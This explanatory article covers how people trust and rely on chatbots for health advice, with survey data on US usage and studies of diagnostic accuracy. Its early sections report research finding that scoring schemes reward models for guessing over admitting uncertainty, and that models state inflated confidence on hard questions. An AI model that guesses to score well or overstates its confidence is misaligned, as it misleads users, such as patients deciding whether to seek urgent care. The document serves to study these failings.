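# Relying on chatbots for health advice and news: trust, calibration and second opinions

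## What trust, reliance and calibration mean when the adviser is a chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, is a conversational program built on a large language model and offered for any kind of question. People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, but also about symptoms, medicines and the news, where a wrong answer can do harm and most users could not spot it. Research on this use of chatbots looks at how much people trust the answers, what they do with them, and whether they follow good answers more readily than bad ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from earlier work by psychologists, who studied how people take advice from one another, and by engineers, who studied how pilots and plant operators deal with automatic controls.

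Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his calf is sore and slightly swollen two days after a long flight. Within seconds he gets a tidy reply that a strained muscle is the most likely cause, that rest and ice should help, and that he should see a doctor if the pain gets worse. This may well be right, but his symptoms can also be the first sign of a blood clot, which needs a doctor's attention the same day. It is Saturday evening, and with no medical training he has to choose between icing his calf at home and going to the emergency department.

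### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot's language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The chatbot picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. This text supplies examples of fluent language but, as *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) notes, it has no labels showing which statements are true or false.

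Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Roughly, a model generates falsehoods at least twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Where there is no pattern to learn, it would often misclassify statements, so it also often generates false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

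Developers then tune the model to give useful answers, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI's post compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put the older model two points ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

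Many chatbots also search. The program turns the question into a query, fetches passages from the web or a document store, and adds them to the question before the model writes its reply, often with citations. This is called retrieval, and it can supply facts too recent or too rare for the model to have learned in training. The model still writes the reply word by word, and it may misreport a page or cite one that has little to do with the claim. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology assistant of this type, called CORA, and asked physicians to check its citations. The physicians judged that 61% of the individual sources supported the answer they accompanied.

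So the man with the sore calf cannot learn much about whether the reply is correct from how well it reads. Good grammar, orderly paragraphs and a calm clinical tone recur throughout the training text, and the model reproduces them equally well when the medical content is wrong.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

He has to decide what he thinks of the answer and what to do about his leg. Everyday speech tends to blur the two, but Lee and See separated them in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that researchers on AI advice still cite for its definitions. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will be right and helpful when one is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, whether adopting it, acting on it or setting it aside.

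Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors, such as lack of time, the effort involved or confidence in one's own judgement, can intervene along the way. Predicting what someone will do from a questionnaire about trust can therefore give the wrong answer. The man might believe every word of the reply and still go to hospital because his wife insists, or he might think little of chatbots and still stay at home because the nearest emergency department is an hour away.

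Lee and See wrote about machines such as autopilots, and they worried about people relying on them too much as well as too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Engineering researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. For advice, the usual terms are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, especially when one's own first judgement was right, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice when one's own first judgement was wrong.

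The distinction matters because much of the research measures only trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and they warn that trust ratings cannot replace such measurements. A rise in trust is good only if the adviser deserves it, which a trust rating does not measure.

### Measuring reliance

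To see what advice does to someone, a researcher needs to know what that person would have thought without it. The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. If the answers are numbers, the weight of advice measures how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

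If someone guesses that a meal contains 400 calories, hears a suggestion of 800 and settles on 500, they have moved 100 calories out of a possible 400, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it completely.

Most people give advice less weight than they should. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants. They treat moving halfway towards the adviser's estimate, a weight of 0.5, as the rational benchmark, since averaging two independent and well-meant estimates usually beats either one alone. Participants moved 37% of the way towards an adviser whom the experimenters described neutrally, 32% towards one who sounded poor and 48% towards one who sounded expert. The description was the only factor that independently predicted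 the overall weight. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. A chatbot that seems expert is therefore likely to influence people more, whether or not it is.

A mean weight of advice of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while the other seven ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that the mean can hide such mixtures. The larger limitation is that the weight of advice measures only how far people move, not whether the advice was good.

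Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that take the quality of the advice into account. They drop every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell afterwards whose judgement the person was following. From what remains they compute:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
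- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both. Under-reliance pulls down RAIR, and over-reliance pulls down RSR.

In an invented example, a person and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions with two options each, so exactly one of them is right every time. The chatbot is right on 70 and the person on 30.

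| What the person does | Switches | Final answers right | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Always switches | 100 | 70 | 100% | 0% |
| Switches on 70 questions picked at random | 70 | 58 (on average) | 70% | 30% |
| Switches on 60 of the chatbot's 70 right answers and 10 of its 30 wrong ones | 70 | 80 | 86% | 67% |

The most trusting user, who always switches, gets ten fewer answers right than the selective one. The two people in the bottom rows both follow the chatbot 70 times, but one gets 22 more answers right than the other. Researchers who only count how often people take AI advice would see no difference between them.

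Being selective is not always best, however. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95 of the 100 disagreements, and the person in the bottom row keeps the same RAIR and RSR. That person now gets about 85 right, but would get 95 right by switching every time. Being selective helps only when someone can recognise enough of the adviser's errors to make up for the good advice they reject. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors look random to that person, the best policy is to follow whichever party is right more often.

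Real participants fall well short of the bottom row. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an older type of text classifier, not a chatbot. By design, the advice was right on half of the 16 reviews. Participants who saw only the advice had an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, so they mostly stuck with their own answers and rejected a lot of good advice. A second group also saw highlights on the words that drove the classifier's verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and their RSR was about the same. The change in reliance did not show up in their average trust rating, which was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 in the first group.

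Experts also misjudge when to rely on a chatbot. In the CORA study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing the assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. At first, the assistant was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. The physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of the 171 (an RAIR of 64.3%) and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 (an RSR of 64.6%). They got 141 of these 219 decisions right, but would have got 171 right by always adopting the assistant's answer. In this study, under-reliance led to more wrong answers (61) than over-reliance did (17).

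When the assistant was wrong and a physician saw no support for its answer in the cited sources, the physician kept a correct first answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source did seem to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the correct one in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the support themselves, so some may have found a citation convincing because they were already inclined to accept the answer. Even so, citing a source does not guarantee that a trained reader will catch an error.

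Researchers have not settled on RAIR and RSR as the standard metrics. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they examined and no agreed metric, which makes results hard to compare across experiments.

### Calibration

The selective user in the table needs some way to tell which answers to follow, and the adviser's own confidence is an obvious candidate. Whether it helps depends on calibration, which is the match between how much people trust an adviser, or how confident it sounds, and how often it is right. Lee and See apply the idea to the person, calling trust that exceeds what a system can do overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. Computer scientists more often apply it to the system. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the usual definition: 80% of the answers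 that a model offers with 80% confidence should be right.

Researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they were overconfident on average, mainly on hard questions. The models were underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. One test gave the models only a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a small company study, asked newer models to read values off charts and state their confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) covers a single model on diagnostic cases, including a few in which signs of Alzheimer-type decline competed with signs of depression.

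| Test | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All question sets, 11 models (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| Age at death to within one year, same models (Michael and colleagues) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| Chart reading, GPT-5.6-sol (Sánchez) | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Chart reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Sánchez) | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| Chart reading, Claude Fable 5 (Sánchez) | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
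| Alzheimer-type decline or depression, nine trials (*Metacognitive Sensitivity*) | 72.8% | 44.4% | +28.4 |

In the first two chart-reading rows, the two models' stated confidence is practically the same, but one model is wrong about five times as often, so a user can't tell from stated confidence which is more accurate. The last row rests on only nine trials, but it illustrates how an average can mislead. The same model was slightly underconfident across all cases, yet its confidence was unreliable on the ambiguous ones.

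Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others when the results are averaged. Researchers therefore often group a model's answers by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. On this measure, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an error of about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 34 for the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while a human tester had the lowest error.

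Even a well-calibrated adviser is useful only if it is more confident when its answers are right than when they are wrong. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for a similar requirement on a person's trust, which should rise and fall with what the system can do.

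The models in these experiments gave a number because the researchers asked for one. An ordinary reply usually conveys confidence through wording and tone, and *When Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that wrong medical advice can look trustworthy because it is given with high certainty. The man with the calf has only the word "likeliest" to go on. It could mean 55% or 95%, and that difference matters when a blood clot is possible.

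### Why health and news are hard cases

RAIR and RSR weight every mistake equally, but some mistakes about health are much more harmful than others. A needless trip to hospital would take up the man's evening and perhaps leave him with a bill, while a missed clot could kill him. Someone who gets 80 answers in 100 right may therefore still be badly served if the other 20 include the emergencies. Mistakes about news usually do less harm to any one reader, but a wrong polling date can make someone miss their chance to vote, and a false report about a public figure can spread widely before anyone corrects it.

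The measures also assume that the person had a first answer and that somebody knows the right one, but often neither is true. Around a third of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a poll cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Many of them presumably asked because they had no idea what the answer was. Zhou and colleagues point out that people looking for health information often lack the knowledge to check a reply. For them, the practical decision may come earlier, when they choose whether to ask a chatbot that question at all.

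Finding out afterwards whether the advice was correct, which researchers call ground-truth feedback, would help most over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that such feedback may not be available in many domains. If the man rests his leg and it feels better by Wednesday, he will probably credit the chatbot, although a small clot can sometimes clear by itself. If he goes to hospital and the scan finds nothing, he may decide that the chatbot was right all along, although going was still the sensible choice. A reader who gets a slightly wrong account of a court ruling is even worse off, because they may never discover the error.

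## Who asks chatbots about health and what they do with the answers

Somewhere between a third and three-fifths of American adults ask a chatbot health questions at least occasionally, and about one in five does so every week. The range is wide because pollsters ask about it in different ways. Their findings on the reasons are more consistent. Most users want a quick answer, and many younger and poorer users also have trouble seeing or paying for a doctor. There is much less evidence on how often people check what a chatbot tells them.

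### How many people ask, and how often

The highest figure comes from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. In May it asked adults how often, "if at all", they used AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice", and about 60% gave an answer other than "never". A month later, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) put the share at 34%, counting anyone who said they "ever use" chatbots for at least one of eight health and medical reasons.

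The two figures may be so far apart because the surveys asked about chatbot use differently. Pew first asked whether people ever used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and put the health questions only to the 51% who said yes (Pew Research Center 2026, detailed results). KFF asked everyone, mentioned "AI tools" as well as chatbots, and offered "occasionally" as an answer. Someone who had once read an AI summary at the top of a search page could reasonably have picked "occasionally".

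KFF's own polls differ almost as much. In February and March, KFF (2026) asked whether people had sought information or advice from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year, and 29% said yes for physical health, 16% for mental health and 32% for one or both. The number of users can hardly have doubled by May. More likely, some people who ask very rarely say no to a question about the past year but choose "occasionally" over "never".

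Two surveys from late 2025 also produced different estimates. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found that 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, including 7% who did so often or extremely often. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 59% never did. Rock Health, a venture fund that invests in digital health, found that 32% of respondents had used chatbots to find health information, double the 16% of a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*.

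| Survey | Sample | What counts as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | At least occasionally | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | 5,111 | At all, even rarely | 41% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever, for any of eight reasons | 34% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 | In the past year | 32% |
| Rock Health, December 2025 | 8,000 | Has used chatbots to find health information | 32% |
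| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | At least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | 5,111 | At least sometimes | 22% |
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | At least weekly | 20% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | 5,111 | Often or extremely often | 7% |
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | Every day | 7% |

KFF's May question is the best guide to heavy use because "every day" and "at least once a week" mean the same thing to everyone who answers. People differ on what counts as "often". Someone who asks about health once a month may choose it, while someone who asks every week may choose "sometimes". Rock Health's data fit KFF's weekly figure. It found that 64% of AI users asked health questions at least weekly, which comes to 20% of adults if "AI users" means the 32% who had used chatbots for health. Rock Health has a commercial interest in the growth of digital health, so it helps that KFF, which has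 none, got the same result.

When KFF asked the same question in June 2024, 17% of adults said they used chatbots for health at least monthly (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024). By May 2026 this had risen to 29%, and the share who never did so had dropped from 63% to 41%. About half of the growth came from people who ask only occasionally. Daily use hardly changed, from 6% to 7%, well within the margin of error. In a February 2026 Pew survey covered by ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 24% of adults used chatbots daily for any purpose, so many daily users evidently don't ask about their health every day.

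A survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with the cost of care, is harder to interpret. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that 25% of adults had used AI for health information or advice, and that 59% of those who had done so in the past 30 days had asked about nutrition or exercise. But West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* reports that 24% of all adults had asked about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. The 59% and 24% figures can both be true only if about 40% of adults were recent users, which is more than the 25% who had reportedly ever used AI for health. Perhaps some people don't think of a diet question as healthcare until they see it on a list.

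Search engines make AI use even harder to count because they can show AI-written answers. Of the recent users in the Gallup survey, 61% had used general chatbots and 55% had used AI built into web search, such as Google's summaries. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,494 adults where they had first turned for health information in the last three months, and 8% named an AI tool while 24% named a search engine. Many of those who named a search engine will also have read an answer written by a language model.

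### Who asks

In the June 2026 Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 and 40% of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Use was also more common among college graduates (44%) than among people with no more than a high school education (23%), and among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income ones (28%). Across racial and ethnic groups, use ranged from 29% of White adults to 56% of Asian adults, although the survey included only Asian adults who speak English.

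Kikuchi and colleagues note that the same groups use chatbots more for all purposes, so these gaps may have little to do with health. The gaps are also smaller for regular use. In KFF's May poll (KFF, 2026), about three in ten adults used AI for health at least monthly, with little difference by income or education.

The evidence on whether uninsured people are more likely to ask chatbots about health is mixed. Pew found in October 2025 that they were somewhat more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age, income and other factors. In KFF's March report, uninsured and insured adults were about as likely to ask about physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had asked about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Age probably explains part of that gap, because young adults are more often uninsured, and 28% of those under 30 had asked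 about their mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

### Why they ask

Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections, asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. "It'll let me know if something's serious or not," she says in an Associated Press article by Swenson and Sanders (2026), *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, used AI to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist. She also asks chatbots whether she should take time off to see a doctor about an ailment or can just keep an eye on it.

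Both women are fairly typical. KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year to rate each of several reasons as major, minor or not a reason. West Health and Gallup asked recent users for a yes or no, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) lists the results.

| Reason | KFF: "major reason" | West Health: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
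| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing a doctor, or before deciding to | 41% | 59% |
| More comfortable looking it up privately (KFF); too embarrassed to talk to a person (West Health) | 36% | 18% |
| Could not afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| No regular provider or no appointment (KFF); could not access a provider (West Health) | 18% | 16% |

The third row shows how much wording matters. Twice as many people said they wanted privacy as said they were embarrassed, and many people would rather look up a rash in private without being ashamed of it. The West Health survey also separates people who could not pay for a visit from the 27% who did not want to. In addition, 42% wanted help outside business hours, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

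Many people use chatbots to understand what a doctor or laboratory has already told them. In the June Pew survey, 22% of all adults used chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. KFF found that 28% of users had asked in large part because they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. It also found that 41% of users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, although most users said they worried about its privacy.

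Fewer people, 15% of adults in the Pew survey and 16% in KFF's, use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. This is a form of triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, from home treatment to an ambulance. Bad triage advice can do more damage than a poor explanation of a lab result, because a patient who has already seen a doctor can usually go back and ask.

Cost matters more to lower-income users, and access to younger ones. Among KFF's users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said a major reason for turning to AI was that they could not afford a provider. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of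 at least $180,000. Higher-income people may be more likely to use chatbots for health, as Pew found, but lack of access to a doctor is more often a reason among lower-income users.

Few people choose a chatbot mainly because they think it is as good as a doctor. In KFF's survey, 18% called this a major reason, though 65% said it was at least a minor one. In Pew's October survey, 48% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly convenient, but 18% called it highly accurate. The equivalent accuracy rating for health care providers was 65%.

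### What they do next

In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had asked a chatbot about physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had done so without following up, so more than half of the users in this age group did not consult a provider.

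Not following up is often sensible. Someone who asks how much protein is in lentils doesn't need an appointment, and nutrition and exercise were among the most common topics in the Gallup survey. To find out whether AI keeps people away from care, pollsters have to ask what people would have done without it. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asked recent users whether, in the past 30 days, there had been a time when they "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them.

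Fourteen percent of recent users said yes, which Raynes and Maese project to 14 million adults, or about one in 20. That projection requires around 40% of adults to be recent users, as the topic figures suggest. If only 25% are, the total is closer to 9 million. West Health's press release adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but this appears to be a misreading of the "no" answers, which would also include people who had no reason to see a doctor that month.

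The 14% figure also doesn't show how much harm was done, because Gallup did not establish whether the skipped visits were needed. The figure would include someone who skipped a visit because a chatbot rightly said that a cold would pass, as well as the man with the sore calf if he stayed home with a clot.

Users mostly judge the results favourably, but some of the benefits they report are hard to verify. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 22% said that AI had helped them catch a health issue earlier, and 19% said that it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, though patients often can't know whether a test they never took was unnecessary. Eleven percent said that AI had given them advice they thought was unsafe, and 20% were not sure whether it had.

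How people check an answer is less well documented. In Rock Health's survey, 42% of users searched for more information after asking a chatbot, 40% consulted a provider and 35% talked to family or friends. Some may have searched to check the answer, and others to follow up something interesting in it. Some users also reported adjusting their medication.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked about checking more directly in a smaller survey of 297 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of these, 12 (19%) had cross-checked what they were told, and 30 (48%) had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following advice as caution, but cautious users might be expected to check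 more, and these users checked less. Perhaps some were just curious and never meant to act on the answer.

With so few people, the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, and the rate of following advice from about 36% to 60%. Prolific's members are also used to doing things online and do not represent the public. The survey came out in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in use, so people who have started asking since then may behave differently. The survey is therefore weak evidence that four in five users never check. KFF's June report suggests that few users of social media and AI verify what they read, but KFF asked only social media users about verification, so the report does not make up for the survey's weakness.

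Checking matters partly because people cannot always recognise a wrong answer by themselves. In the Pew Research Center's October 2025 survey, half of Americans said they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate (Pew Research Center, 2026). In KFF's May poll, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI, compared with 80% for information from a doctor. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident about information from AI. Such confidence does not show that people can actually tell the difference, and KFF has also found that people who use social media or AI for health information at least weekly are more likely to endorse myths about vaccines.

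Surveys differ on how much users trust the answers, again partly because they offer different response options. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. Gallup found that only 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of such information, 4% strongly, but it let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third did. Either way, many people act on health advice from AI without being sure it is right, as they often do with advice from a neighbour or a pharmacist.

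### As well as a doctor, or instead of one

Most people who ask chatbots about health do so in addition to getting medical care. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users said they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards, and nearly half of users said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider. Doctors may benefit too. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told the Associated Press that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI, though he called it "an assistant but not an expert". When patients bring a chatbot's wrong theory to an appointment, the doctor also has a chance to correct it.

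Using a chatbot in place of a doctor is less common but not rare. KFF's figures imply that about 6% of all American adults used AI for health in the past year and had the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may often be a search engine, a relative or nothing at all, rather than a doctor, so a chatbot that is right most of the time could be an improvement. It can explain what a medicine is for, or tell someone that a symptom they have been ignoring needs attention. If they reject good advice because it comes from a machine, they lose more than a patient who can call a doctor in the morning would.

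People who use chatbots because they can't see a doctor also have the least protection when the advice is wrong. Tamara Ruppart, a director in Los Angeles with a family history of breast cancer, told the Associated Press that she finds chatbots too risky for health questions and asks the doctors in her husband's family instead. Someone without insurance or medical relatives can't do that. If the chatbot wrongly says that a lump is harmless, they may have no later appointment where a doctor could find it, and if it rightly tells them to go to hospital, they may still be unable to pay. Cost probably sends fewer people to chatbots in the many other countries that charge patients little or nothing to see a doctor, though long waits could have the same effect. How often chatbots tell people with an emergency to stay at home therefore matters a great deal for those who can't see a doctor.

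## How accurate health answers are when ordinary people do the asking

The best current chatbots plan the next steps as well as doctors do, and in some tests better, when given a full written description of a patient. People who consult chatbots about their own symptoms benefit less. They leave out important facts, the chatbot often gives advice before asking enough questions, and they then have to choose among the possibilities it lists. In a British trial with older models, people who used a chatbot did no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

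### What models can do with a complete case

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a specialised medical system, on 150 primary care cases. Two of the scores below, for the choice of tests and the first treatment, run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of cases rated poor or very poor.

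| | Choice of tests | First treatment | Poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

The physicians came last on all three measures and received more than four times as many poor verdicts as Opus. Written cases leave out some of what doctors do well, such as noticing that someone looks ill, but that probably doesn't fully explain a gap of more than 20 points. A Microsoft system also did well on harder cases, correctly diagnosing 83% of complex simulated ones, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

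A study for a June 2026 conference seems to contradict this. Physicians judged 76.2% of chatbot answers to everyday health questions accurate, and Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes the error rate as roughly double that of human physicians. However, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-8b, none of them newer than 2024, so the study is weaker evidence about the chatbots of 2026. The 212 questions came from 34 staff and students in a contest that offered eight prizes for the most accurate answers and one for the answer most likely to cause harm, so they were not a typical sample. The nine physicians graded the answers but did not answer the questions themselves, so the comparison with human error is indirect.

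Whoever writes a test case does part of the doctor's work by deciding which facts matter and putting them in order, whereas a doctor seeing a real patient has to ask for those facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the referral letter and the patient's own account led doctors to the diagnosis they finally accepted. Someone using a chatbot alone gets no such interview unless the chatbot conducts one. In a BMJ Future Health column (2026), the doctor Helen Salisbury compared high test scores with drugs that work in a test tube but not in people.

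### A trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to take the role of a patient. They recruited participants through Prolific between August and October 2024, aiming for groups that resembled the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten stories about someone who falls ill at home, with illnesses ranging from a common cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Every story also included irrelevant details about the person's habits and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

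They then chose which service the person needed on a five-step scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Three doctors had revised the stories until they agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

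The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to Meta's Llama 3, and one to Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before it answered. All three models are now old. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the stories directly to the models.

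| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | roughly 45% | about 43% |

The 45% is an estimate because Bean and colleagues report the comparison as odds. People using their usual methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. They were also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out. The differences between the groups in judging the level of care needed were small enough to be due to chance. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

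The drop in accuracy from about 95% for the models alone to under 35% for people using them probably overstates how much is lost when a person relays the case. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it does not explain why people did better without a chatbot. Choosing the right level of care matters more in practice, and the models often got this wrong even when given the full case. Someone who copied GPT-4o's choice every time would have picked the wrong service in about a third of cases.

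Participants also earned only £2.25. They did not have the symptoms themselves, so they could not answer a chatbot's questions about details missing from the story, such as whether the pain was worse lying down. Real patients can answer such questions and have more reason to try, although they may also be frightened, in pain or unwilling to hear bad news.

### Where the conversations broke down

In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. Out of 100 cases, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95 when given all the details, but they mentioned one to the participant in about 69. Participants wrote one down in fewer than 35, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

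Some of the early loss of accuracy came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Other users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite narrow answers. People without medical training may not know to mention a recent flight when they ask about a sore leg.

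A doctor would ask a patient with a sore calf about recent flights, but chatbots often don't ask such questions, or don't ask them soon enough. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent four short, misspelled opening messages to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One read "leg sore maybe pulled it", from an imaginary patient with one swollen calf after a long ride. All three models recommended care for a strained muscle before asking anything about the risk of a clot. Across the four cases, nine of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the message was "chest hurt", all three models began with warning signs and questions. They were most likely to skip the questions when the patient made the problem sound harmless.

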